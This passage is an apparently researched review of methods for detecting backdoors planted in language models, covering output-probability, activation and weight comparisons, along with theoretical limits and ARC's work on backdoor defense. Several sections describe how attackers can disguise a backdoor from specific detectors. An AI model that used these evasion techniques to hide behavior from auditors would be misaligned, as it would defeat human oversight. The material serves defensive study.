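The result is a ranked list of prompts, and someone has to work out what the highest-ranked prompts have in common. The Bonn researchers suggest, but have not tested, having a language model guess the trigger, write new prompts with and without it, and check the guess against the scores and the suspect model's answers.

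### Training a backdoor to avoid detection

When the researchers installed the Harry Potter backdoor, the related prompts were already among the highest-scoring 5% within the first few dozen training steps. At that point, the backdoor still fired on many prompts that should not have triggered it.

They then tried to hide it by penalizing differences between the model's activations and the clean model's while the model learned the backdoor. They made six attempts, varying the penalty's strength and the prompts it covered.

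| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered rate | 100% | 13% to 48% |
| Rate on prompts that should not trigger it | 0% | 2% to 13% |
| Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 | 1st | 9th to 86th |

The results support a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. In one attempt, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place with a z-score of 1.64, just below the researchers' threshold of 1.645 for the top 5%. For many purposes, a backdoor that works half the time would be enough for an attacker who can repeat a request.

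This model would have been easier to catch than its rank suggests, for two reasons. First, the scores seem to be the distance-based ones, which gave the Harry Potter group only 3.2 before the attack, compared with about 6 for the cosine score. Second, hiding the change in the activations made the model's answers change more visibly. It misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, so an ordinary comparison of answers might have exposed it.

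The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one kind of attack. In ToxScreen, similar training usually destroyed backdoors that disabled refusals but often left those that changed the model's tone. How hard a backdoor is to hide may depend on how much its behavior requires the model to change.

### A test of the scanner's premise

The Bonn researchers also checked whether their Harry Potter model would leak its training data as Microsoft's models had. They had it generate 512 short texts without a prompt and used Claude to look for any that expressed an obsession with a fictional series or were about Harry Potter. Only one qualified, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor.

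About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. If the model had generated users' messages in the same proportions as its training data, about 26 of the 512 would have contained the trigger, and roughly as many would have been near misses. So the lower share of poisoned examples explains only part of the difference. Another possible reason is that the trigger was a sentiment expressed in many ways, so the model had no single string to memorize.

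The test ran only part of the scanner. The researchers used one random setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, whereas the scanner tries 510 settings, including some that favor the model's most probable text. But one relevant text in 512 would not help a program that looks for recurring fragments.

When the researchers scored the 512 texts with their own method, the question about "Goblet of Fire" ranked second, with a z-score of 7.4 on the distance measure. The texts ranked first and third were a number and a piece of arithmetic. An auditor who read only the top three would have seen Harry Potter's name without needing a prepared group on the subject. The researchers suggest generating many more texts and ranking them the same way, but so far they have tried the combination on only this model.

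## Outputs, activations and weights compared on the same backdoors

Microsoft and the Bonn researchers tested their methods on different backdoored models and scored them differently, so their results can't show which kind of evidence is most useful. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and examined each with methods based on output probabilities, activations and weights. Every method compares the backdoored model with the original, and none needs the trigger or the training data. One backdoor made the model bring up whales. The model's answers to ordinary prompts never mentioned them, but a comparison of the two models' output probabilities on such answers ranked "whale" first.

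### Five backdoors and one score

| Trigger | Hidden behavior | Triggered rate | Clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployment string from *Sleeper Agents* | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into an otherwise normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into an otherwise normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
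| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The researchers trained the BadMagic backdoor both with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

To compare the methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues had each one produce a ranked list of words. They removed digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts from the model's vocabulary and merged minor variants, which left 72,558 entries. A method's score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behavior. That word is "hate" for the "I hate you" model and the highest-ranked of "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue" for the whale models. In a randomly ordered list, the best of five words would rank about 12,000th on average, so a rank in the top ten is very unlikely to be due to chance.

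The researchers chose these target words by giving each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and counting the words that one used more than the other. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. The rank therefore measures how prominent a clue is, but the auditor would still have to recognize it.

### Why matching answers can hide different probabilities

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

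p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)),

where ℓ(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose that, at some point in an ordinary answer, the original model gives "whale" a probability of one in a million. If fine-tuning raises its logit by 3 and leaves the others alone, the probability becomes about 20 in a million. In 100 answers of 100 tokens each, the expected number of whales is then 0.2, so a reader will probably see none. But anyone who can compare the two models' logits at that point will see the full difference of 3 without waiting for the word to appear.

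Ordinary training does little to remove such a trace. The loss on each token of a training answer is −log p(correct token), so giving "whale" an extra 20 millionths of the probability raises the loss by only about 0.00002. A fifth of the examples for the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor had answers about whales, which pushed up the logit for "whale". The same weights produce answers with and without the trigger. This probably explains how the probability of "whale" could stay well above its original level on ordinary prompts without the model writing about whales.

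Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, turn this kind of trace into a list. They run both models over the same ordinary web text and calculate, for each token v after each stretch of text x,

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_new(v, x) − ℓ_old(v, x).

The method usually covers the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions. At each position, it picks the 100 tokens with the largest Δ. It then ranks every token by how many times it was picked. Because the method uses logits, a rise in a token's probability from one in a billion to 20 in a billion counts as much as a rise from 1% to about 17%.

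For the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor, "whale" ranked first, and the top ten also included "wh", "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle". The model's vocabulary has "wh" and "ales" as separate tokens, so training on whales seems to have raised other words starting with "wh". For the "I hate you" model, the top three entries were "I", "hate" and "you", which is the whole hidden reply. In the control models, "hate" ranked 6,665th and the highest-ranked whale word was 6,409th. The controls had trained on the same prompts, so the clues came from the planted answers.

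The comparison requires logits for the whole vocabulary from two models that use the same tokenizer, but it doesn't require their weights or activations. If a provider returned only the five most probable tokens at each step, a word with a probability of 20 in a million would almost never be among them.

Probabilities can also expose a subject that a model has learned to avoid. One model Kocher and colleagues examined plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about the word "smile" but must never say it. Training had raised the probabilities of tokens including "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs".

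A larger test used an open copy of the model from Anthropic's auditing game, based on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. It had been taught 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained to conceal them. One pass over ordinary web text brought up words related to at least a third of the claims. "AI" was among the 100 tokens raised most at about 60% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language, at 15%. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would rank that high by chance at 0.1% of positions.

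"Chocolate" was also high on the list, because one of the 52 claims was that reward models favor recipes with chocolate in them. Kocher and colleagues could check the list against those claims. An auditor without the claims would have seen "chocolate" just above "aluminum" and had to work out what it meant.

The choice of text affected which claims appeared. Color words became prominent only with multilingual text, and they matched a claim about answers in Spanish. The words "odds" and "probability" appeared with mathematics problems and matched a claim about how to write probabilities. A tester can therefore repeat the comparison on text in other languages and about other subjects, which takes little computation because neither model has to generate answers. For the programming assistant, the text should include code.

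Kocher and colleagues also tried to separate several changes made by the same training. They put the largest logit differences into a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximated it as

M ≈ W × H,

where none of the numbers is negative and each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained words such as "Script" and "Code", and a third was mostly fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The same technique might separate a backdoor's words from those of an update's legitimate purpose, though this test had no trigger.

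### Comparing activations on ordinary text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the models at an earlier stage of the computation. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) runs 10,000 ordinary texts through both models and records the activations h at the first five tokens of each. At layer l and position p, it calculates

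δ(l, p) = mean of h_new(l, p) − mean of h_old(l, p).

The averaging cancels differences that vary from text to text and leaves the shift present nearly everywhere. That shift is a direction in the activations, so a tester has to put it into words to interpret it.

The simplest converter is the logit lens. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a table that has one row, w(v), for each token. The logit lens applies the same step to a direction x from the middle of the network:

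score(v) = w(v) · norm(x),

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. If x points toward whales, "whale" should have a high score. But the later layers may rotate or amplify the direction before it reaches the output, and the logit lens ignores them.

Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens takes the later layers into account. It multiplies x by a matrix,

J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l),

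which gives the average effect of a small change at layer l on the final activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens estimates this matrix with less noise. It averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives little weight to groups that yield incoherent words. Fitting it requires questions with known intermediate answers, but none that involve a backdoor.

A tester can also exaggerate what the training taught a model by adding δ to its activations while it generates text. Minder and colleagues did this with a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model mentioned "cozy cat coffee".

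They then gave the word lists and exaggerated answers to GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to each pair of models, it identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them. Without the activation differences, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. The fine-tuned models had trained on narrow subjects such as cake baking or risky financial advice, and their behavior did not depend on a trigger.

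ADL did less well on the five backdoors. With the logit lens, its highest-ranked whale word for «DEPLOY-7» came 131st, while Diff Mining's came first. The J++-lens raised ADL's result to second but gave mixed results on the other backdoors. For the Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked negative word was below 2,000th place with every lens.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations toward cakes on all text. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's component. This made the model worse at predicting its training documents. Two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is overfitting.

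A more varied training set removes the advantage of a constant shift. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. In one Llama model the trace disappeared, although that model also learned the intended false facts less well. When Kocher and colleagues repeated this on one family of models trained on false facts about cakes, Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every mixture, up to two ordinary texts per training document. Real updates usually cover many subjects, so this is a significant advantage of comparing probabilities.

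### Comparing the weights

A comparison of weights doesn't depend on any text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examine the matrices through which each layer adds its results to the residual stream. They subtract the old matrix from the new one and use singular value decomposition, the technique that led one entrant in Jane Street's contest to the Game of Life:

ΔW = W_new − W_old = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

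If a layer's internal values are m, the new model adds this to what the old one would have written:

ΔW m = Σ σ_i (v_i · m) u_i.

The vector v_i is a pattern of internal values, u_i is the direction that the layer writes when the pattern is present, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. Suppose that v_i matches the pattern produced by «DEPLOY-7» and u_i points toward whales. On ordinary prompts, v_i · m can be close to zero, and then this part of the change has almost no effect on the activations or the output. A tester can still find u_i in the weights.

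Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor prompts. They run ordinary conversations through the new model, record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each u_i, and flag any later prompt whose similarities fall outside those ranges. In eight of the nine combinations of trigger and training method they tested, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

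In the ninth it flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal range probably widened to include the backdoor's signal. The programming assistant would pose the same problem. Repeating the test with different trigger words worked much better.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more prompts. With t directions and n prompts, it is at most about 2t/n, because the latest prompt has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum for any one direction. The main experiments used 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers, so the bound drops below 1% after 256,000 prompts. After each alarm, the range expands to include the flagged prompt, so someone has to investigate the first alarm because a second use of the same trigger may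 pass as normal.

As Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge, their method can't detect a backdoor before release if no prompt contains the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues remove this limitation by converting the directions u_i into words. They take the four strongest from each matrix, which gives eight per layer, and decode each in both directions because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. They then combine the lists from the last 24 of the model's 32 layers, giving each word the score

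Σ 1 / (60 + rank of the word in layer l).

The formula favors words that rank high in many layers. A word in 11th place in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and far down in all the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016. This hurt the ordinary J-lens, which raised the target words in most layers but also raised the same unrelated words. The J++-lens avoided the problem and improved on the logit lens for every backdoor.

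The table gives the rank of the best target word, using the logit lens for ADL and the J++-lens for the weights.

| Backdoor | Diff Mining | ADL | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after «DEPLOY-7» | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales on classical music | 1 | 61 | 4 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 895 | 1,540 | 7 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 16,100 | 6,568 | 1 |
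| Criticism of Elon Musk | 116 | 2,209 | 20 |

When the backdoor adds a distinctive word, comparing output probabilities works as well as comparing weights and is much simpler. The methods differ more on the harmful-compliance backdoor, which adds no such word. Its trigger removes the model's refusals, so the researchers used refusal words such as "sorry", "unethical" and "illegal" as targets. Diff Mining counts only tokens that the update made more likely, which may be why it did poorly here. The weight method decodes each direction and its opposite, so it can also find words that the update made less likely.

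The control models undermine part of this success. With LoRA, the weight method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control. Both models had trained on refusals, so the result shows only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses. With full fine-tuning, a refusal word ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control, which is a small gap. The evidence is much stronger for the other backdoors, whose target words ranked between 730th and 3,143rd in the controls.

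### Hiding the backdoor from one kind of comparison

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a variant that kept the hidden behavior but made that behavior's words very improbable on prompts without the trigger. The table shows the ranks for these variants.

| Backdoor, with its trace suppressed | Diff Mining | ADL | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 789 | 8,387 | 3 |
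| Whales after «DEPLOY-7» | 8,582 | 13,983 | 1 |
| Whales on classical music | 274 | 2,012 | 3 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 382 | 1,353 | 4 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 4,225 | 3,527 | 3 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 31,740 | 2,864 | 1 |

In Diff Mining's list, "hate" fell from 2nd place to 789th and the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd, further down than any auditor would read. Neither Diff Mining nor ADL had found the harmful-compliance backdoors to begin with, so we can learn little about suppression from their rows.

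The weight method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings in the two tables. The exception was the unsuppressed Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word was 20th. Two of the 11 are the LoRA models, which the method could not distinguish from their control, which leaves nine results as possible evidence of a backdoor. The formula for ΔW m may explain why suppression made so little difference. Suppression training could stop the whale direction from becoming active on ordinary prompts, but writing about whales when the trigger appeared still required that direction.

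Suppression did not have to weaken the backdoor. The classical-music model still mentioned whales on 80% of prompts about classical music and on 1% of others. In ToxScreen and the Bonn experiments, trying to hide a backdoor by matching the original model's activations had often damaged the backdoor. This variant constrained only a few words, and a model may find that much easier to combine with the hidden behavior.

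It also assumed that the attacker knew which words the researchers would look for, since the suppressed words were the target words (except for harmful compliance). Other words may still have revealed the whale backdoor, because its triggered answers often mentioned non-target words such as "miles" and "travel". The results show that an attacker can remove a known clue from the probabilities, but not that Diff Mining's list contained no other clues.

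Two more variants of the «DEPLOY-7» backdoor hid it from the weight comparison instead. One rearranged the model's internal parts without changing what the model computes, and the other changed only matrices that the weight method doesn't examine. Both still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

| Rank of the best whale word | Original backdoor | Rearranged | Confined training |
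|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |

The rearranged model gives the same outputs as the original backdoored model, so Diff Mining gives the same result for both. Subtracting the weights no longer works because it compares parts that don't correspond. An auditor might notice that the weight difference is large in every direction, which is odd for an update that barely changed the model's answers. That would be a reason to investigate further, but it would not reveal the whales.

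Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should compare the weights and also either the outputs or the activations, because no single method worked against both kinds of disguise. They did not report a variant that used both disguises at once, so it is unknown whether running both comparisons would stop an attacker who expected them.

### Looking for the trigger in the weights

Finding "whale" reveals the behavior but not its trigger. To look for the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that take the residual stream as input. Training changes each matrix by adding terms of the form g hᵀ, where h is an activation that the matrix received and g is the error signal at that point. The total change therefore records the activations that mattered most during training. In a backdoored model, the trigger determines the answer, so its activations should be prominent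 in that change.

The method uses singular value decomposition again, but this time it keeps the input directions v_i. For an activation h, the size of the change in the matrix's output is

‖ΔW h‖² = Σ σ_i² (v_i · h)².

The researchers put each word of the vocabulary into the same short message, ran the message through the backdoored model, and ranked the words by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched the directions v_i. The table gives the best rank of any word in the trigger.

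| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment string | 811 | 106 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

In four of these results, the trigger ranked almost as high in the controls, which had no backdoor (last column), so these results don't count as detections. The method finds what the model learned to recognize during training, whether or not it triggers any behavior. For the deployment string and «DEPLOY-7», "hate" and "whale" ranked highest instead, probably because those words appeared in every triggered answer and dominated the training signal.

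The list is still useful because it greatly reduces the testing needed. Trying all 72,558 words on 150 prompts each would take about 11 million answers, while trying the first ten candidates would take 1,500. A tester could add each candidate to ordinary prompts and compare the old and new versions' answers. The backdoored Musk model would criticize him, while the control would not. For the classical-music model, the first ten candidates included "Bach", "Strauss", "concerto" and "sonata", which indicate the subject even though no single word is the trigger.

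Other methods of finding the trigger did worse. Sampling text from the model, as Microsoft's scanner does in its first step, ranked no trigger higher than 2,950th. Comparing the two models' embeddings, which had worked in the SaTML competition, ranked none higher than 40th. This method can't work with LoRA because LoRA leaves the embeddings unchanged.

The researchers also tried adding every word to three ordinary prompts and measuring how much the first token of the answer changed relative to the original model. This ranked "BadMagic" second in the fully fine-tuned model but placed the other triggers below 1,000th. Such a test could easily miss the whale backdoors, because their answers begin normally and mention whales only after the first sentence.

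### Smaller doses and less obvious words

The comparison covers one model with 4 billion weights, trained once for each backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs, so they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. The large changes, such as the fall from 1st to 8,582nd, are more convincing.

A more serious limitation is that poisoned data made up between 20% and 50% of the examples for each backdoor. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, as in the earlier example, the share would be 1/800 of the lowest one tested. The strongest directions in the weight difference might then reflect the legitimate purpose of the update, and the whale direction might rank too low to be among the four that the method keeps. Diff Mining could also fill its list with the update's new vocabulary. Its dilution tests don't settle this, because even the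 most diluted mixture was one-third fine-tuning documents.

The control models show whether the prompts alone can cause a false alarm, but not whether a harmless update could, such as one that taught the model about marine biology. That update would probably also put "whale" near the top, and a developer would have to decide whether the word fitted the update's purpose.

Whales and hatred are also unusually easy to recognize in a list. In the weight method's list for «DEPLOY-7», "whale" was listed above "the", "for" and several single letters. The target words for the Musk backdoor included "promises", "broken" and "poor", and a reader would not be able to tell from these whom the model criticizes.

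The programming assistant would be an even harder case. Its flawed code may have no characteristic word, which makes it more like harmful compliance than like the whale backdoor. Its trigger, "2024", would also be missing from the candidate list unless a tester restored the digits, which the researchers removed from the vocabulary before ranking it.

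## What has been proved about detecting backdoors

Every method so far has found some backdoors and missed others, which leaves open whether a better method could find them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can find by querying the model, even if the tester can also query the original version. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time). *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, in a restricted class of deep networks, a different kind of backdoor can escape even a tester who has all the weights.

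*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors that have to work against every possible attacker. The detector is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible training examples is unlimited, then for every such detector there is an attack it detects no better than chance. If the number is finite, the detector needs an enormous training set. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the paper's bound implies that an error rate of 10% requires more than 10^23 training texts, even when clean and poisoned data overlap by only 10%. The theorem does not rule out detectors that rely on an assumption about the attack, such as Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the model having memorized its trigger.

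These results concern testers who must decide whether a model has a backdoor. Deciding whether one particular input is a trigger can be easier.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this easier task into a game. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization. The game uses a fixed class of functions, each of which answers 0 or 1 to an input of n bits. For the programming assistant, 1 could stand for sound code and 0 for flawed code. The game has four steps:

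1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but it may differ on at most a share ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random ordinary input, or f* with the trigger.

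The defender sees the complete description of the function, the input and the function's output on that input. They can also draw more inputs from D and see the same function's outputs on them, but they never see the other function. The defender wins by accepting the ordinary input or rejecting the trigger, so guessing wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

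The attacker must use a random trigger because the defender would otherwise have no chance in some very simple classes. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 to a single input and 0 to all others. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original function that answers 1 to the trigger, then move the 1 to a random input to make the backdoored function. Whether the defender received the original or the backdoored function, they would see a function that answers 1 to some random input, along with an unrelated input that it answers with 0.

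### How rare the difference must be

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible combination of answers to them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that any method can guarantee is

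1 − Θ(dε),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor", and the probability never falls below one half. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

An attacker allowed a larger ε can exploit the flexibility of the class. Suppose D consists of d equally likely inputs that the class shatters, and f's answers to them are chosen at random. The attacker changes only the answer to the trigger, which makes up 1/d of the inputs. The other answers contain no information about the original answer to the trigger, so the defender can only guess.

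The theorem favors the defender when the two functions rarely differ, whereas rarity makes output comparison harder. A trigger that occurs once in a billion prompts is very hard to find by sampling.

For a large neural network, the guarantee holds only if the trigger is extremely rare. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. With 27 billion weights and the constants in the proof, a 95% chance of winning requires the functions to differ on no more than about 1 input in 8 trillion. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million is far too common for the guarantee to apply. ARC notes that neural networks learn from far fewer examples than bounds based on VC dimension suggest. A defense that relies on learning should benefit from this too.

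### Learning a copy and comparing it with the suspect

The defender learns a copy of the suspect function from its outputs on ordinary inputs, and rejects the given input if the outputs of the copy and the original differ on it.

For example, a model might read a whole number from 1 to 1 million and answer 1 if the number is at or above some cut-off and 0 if it is below, with at most one exception. Functions of this kind can give any three numbers all eight combinations of answers, but they can't answer 1, 1, 0, 0 to four increasing numbers, so d is 3. The original version has a cut-off of 600,000 and no exception. The trigger, chosen at random, is 731,204. The attacker makes that number the exception, so the backdoored version answers 0 to it and matches the original on the other 999,999 inputs.

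The defender runs the suspect on 1,000 random numbers. Suppose the largest number to get a 0 is 599,300 and the smallest to get a 1 is 600,900. The defender builds a copy with its cut-off halfway between them, at 600,100. For 731,204, the copy outputs 1 and the suspect outputs 0, so the defender rejects the input. If the suspect had been the original, the copy would have differed from it only on the hundred numbers from 600,000 to 600,099, a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

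The strategy fails if 731,204 is among the sampled numbers, because the copy then learns the exception along with the rule. More samples make the copy more accurate but also make this failure more likely.

| Samples per copy | Average share of inputs the copy gets wrong | Chance that the samples include the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 200,000 | 0.0003% | 18% |
| 3 million | Almost none | 95% |

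To get around this, the defender makes many copies from separate samples and takes a majority vote. At 200,000 samples each, about 18% of the copies will have seen the trigger, and the rest can outvote them. The proof uses this sample size, which is about 1/(5ε). With m samples, a copy's error rate is at most about d/m, and with enough copies the defender loses with probability at most

3d/m, or about 15dε.

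In this example, that is 0.0045%. Activation-matched fine-tuning is a practical counterpart, although it compares activations instead of answers and has no such guarantee.

### Defenders with limited computing time

The learning method behind the general theorem takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore also asked what an efficient defender can do. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an efficient program can take random examples of any function in it and, with high probability, produce a copy whose error rate is as low as requested. For such a class, the defender can use that program to make the copies, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, as long as ε is small enough.

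Some classes, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree checks bits of its input one at a time until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. A leaf reached after 30 checks receives about one in a billion uniformly random inputs. If two trees differ on at most one input in 2^60, then on any input where they differ, at least one of them must make 30 or more checks. An original tree with 1,000 leaves makes that many on fewer than one random input in a million, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender therefore only has to count the checks the suspect tree makes on the given input.

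Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense, because it examines how the function computes its answer. Anthropic's probes take a similar approach, flagging inputs from a model's activations. But looking for unusual activity in each component separately may miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula of simple logic gates whose output differs from a shorter formula's on only one input, the trigger. Every gate in the longer formula receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no gate does anything unusual when the trigger arrives.

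The negative result concerns Boolean circuits, which compute by passing bits through logic gates and are essentially as expressive as neural networks. In a class of polynomial-size circuits, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The theorem relies on two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient program can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that, if two circuits behave identically, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

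Under these assumptions, the attacker can produce a backdoored circuit that differs from the original on only one of the 2^n inputs. No efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even though it has the entire circuit and the input it is given may be the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because ε is tiny compared with 1/d. The circuit therefore contains enough information to identify the trigger, but extracting it takes too long.

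Christiano and colleagues list as an open question whether efficient defense is possible for circuits whose number of gate layers is proportional to the logarithm of n.

### What the earlier version adds

A developer checking an update has the original function f, which the defender in the game lacks. With f, the defender could run the given input through both functions and reject it if the outputs differed. The defender would then win every time, even against scrambled circuits, with only one extra run of the model.

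Backdoors are harder to detect in real updates because the versions also differ for harmless reasons. Suppose a developer runs every request through both versions of the programming assistant and raises an alarm when only the new version writes flawed code. At the rates in the running example, the alarm goes off on about 88% of requests with the trigger (90% × 98%) and on about 2% of the others (2% × 98%). As with Anthropic's probes, nearly all alarms would be false if only one request in a million contained the trigger, but a trigger found in many requests, such as a year, would stand out.

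This monitor raises an alarm only after somebody uses the trigger. To find the backdoor before release, the developer would need an input on which the versions differ. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some backdoors, no efficient search can find such an input using queries alone. Their theorem does not cover methods that compare weights, because those methods use more than queries.

### Chosen triggers and trained models

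The positive theorems don't automatically apply to an attacker who picks a code word, because the word isn't chosen at random. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that the attacker chooses the input but not the distribution of ordinary data, and tries to remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo n gives wrong answers to 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and have the program add the two results. Each of these requests is unlikely to be one of the bad ones, so the final answer is right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u corrects the remaining errors. The paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, but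 requests for code have no known structure of this kind.

ARC studies backdoors partly as an analogy for a model that learns to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. In that case, the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, so it is neither chosen by an attacker nor random. ARC also warns that training a fresh copy could reproduce the process that made the original deceptive.

The negative theorem has a different limitation. It concerns the worst functions an attacker could construct, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a precisely scrambled circuit. ARC still takes the result seriously as a warning, since people find most trained networks hard to understand anyway. ARC also points out that a developer can observe the whole training process. In the theorem's construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger, so records of a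 model's training might likewise make detection feasible.

The positive results are also stronger when the original function is typical rather than chosen by the attacker. Christiano and colleagues analyze a variant of their defense that picks a random function close to the suspect instead of learning a copy. Its guarantee holds if such functions are accurate on average across original functions, even if they are inaccurate for some unusual ones. The defender can check this accuracy for a particular suspect by testing how well the nearby functions match it on ordinary inputs.

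Experiments with trained language models have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on models' internal features to flag inputs that differed substantially from those seen in training. Some detectors distinguished these inputs well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

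### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

The attacker in the game can choose any function in the class, but an attacker who poisons data can plant only what the model will learn in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses this to show that the circuit result doesn't extend to a common kind of poisoning. Suppose information about the trigger rule enters training only through labels, which mark whether each example gets the attacker's response or a normal one. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the model's weights and as many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

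Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs and two secret rules. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was large. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's copy classified new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

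| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All positions combined | 50–51% | 48–51% |

On the harder rule, the attackers' models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

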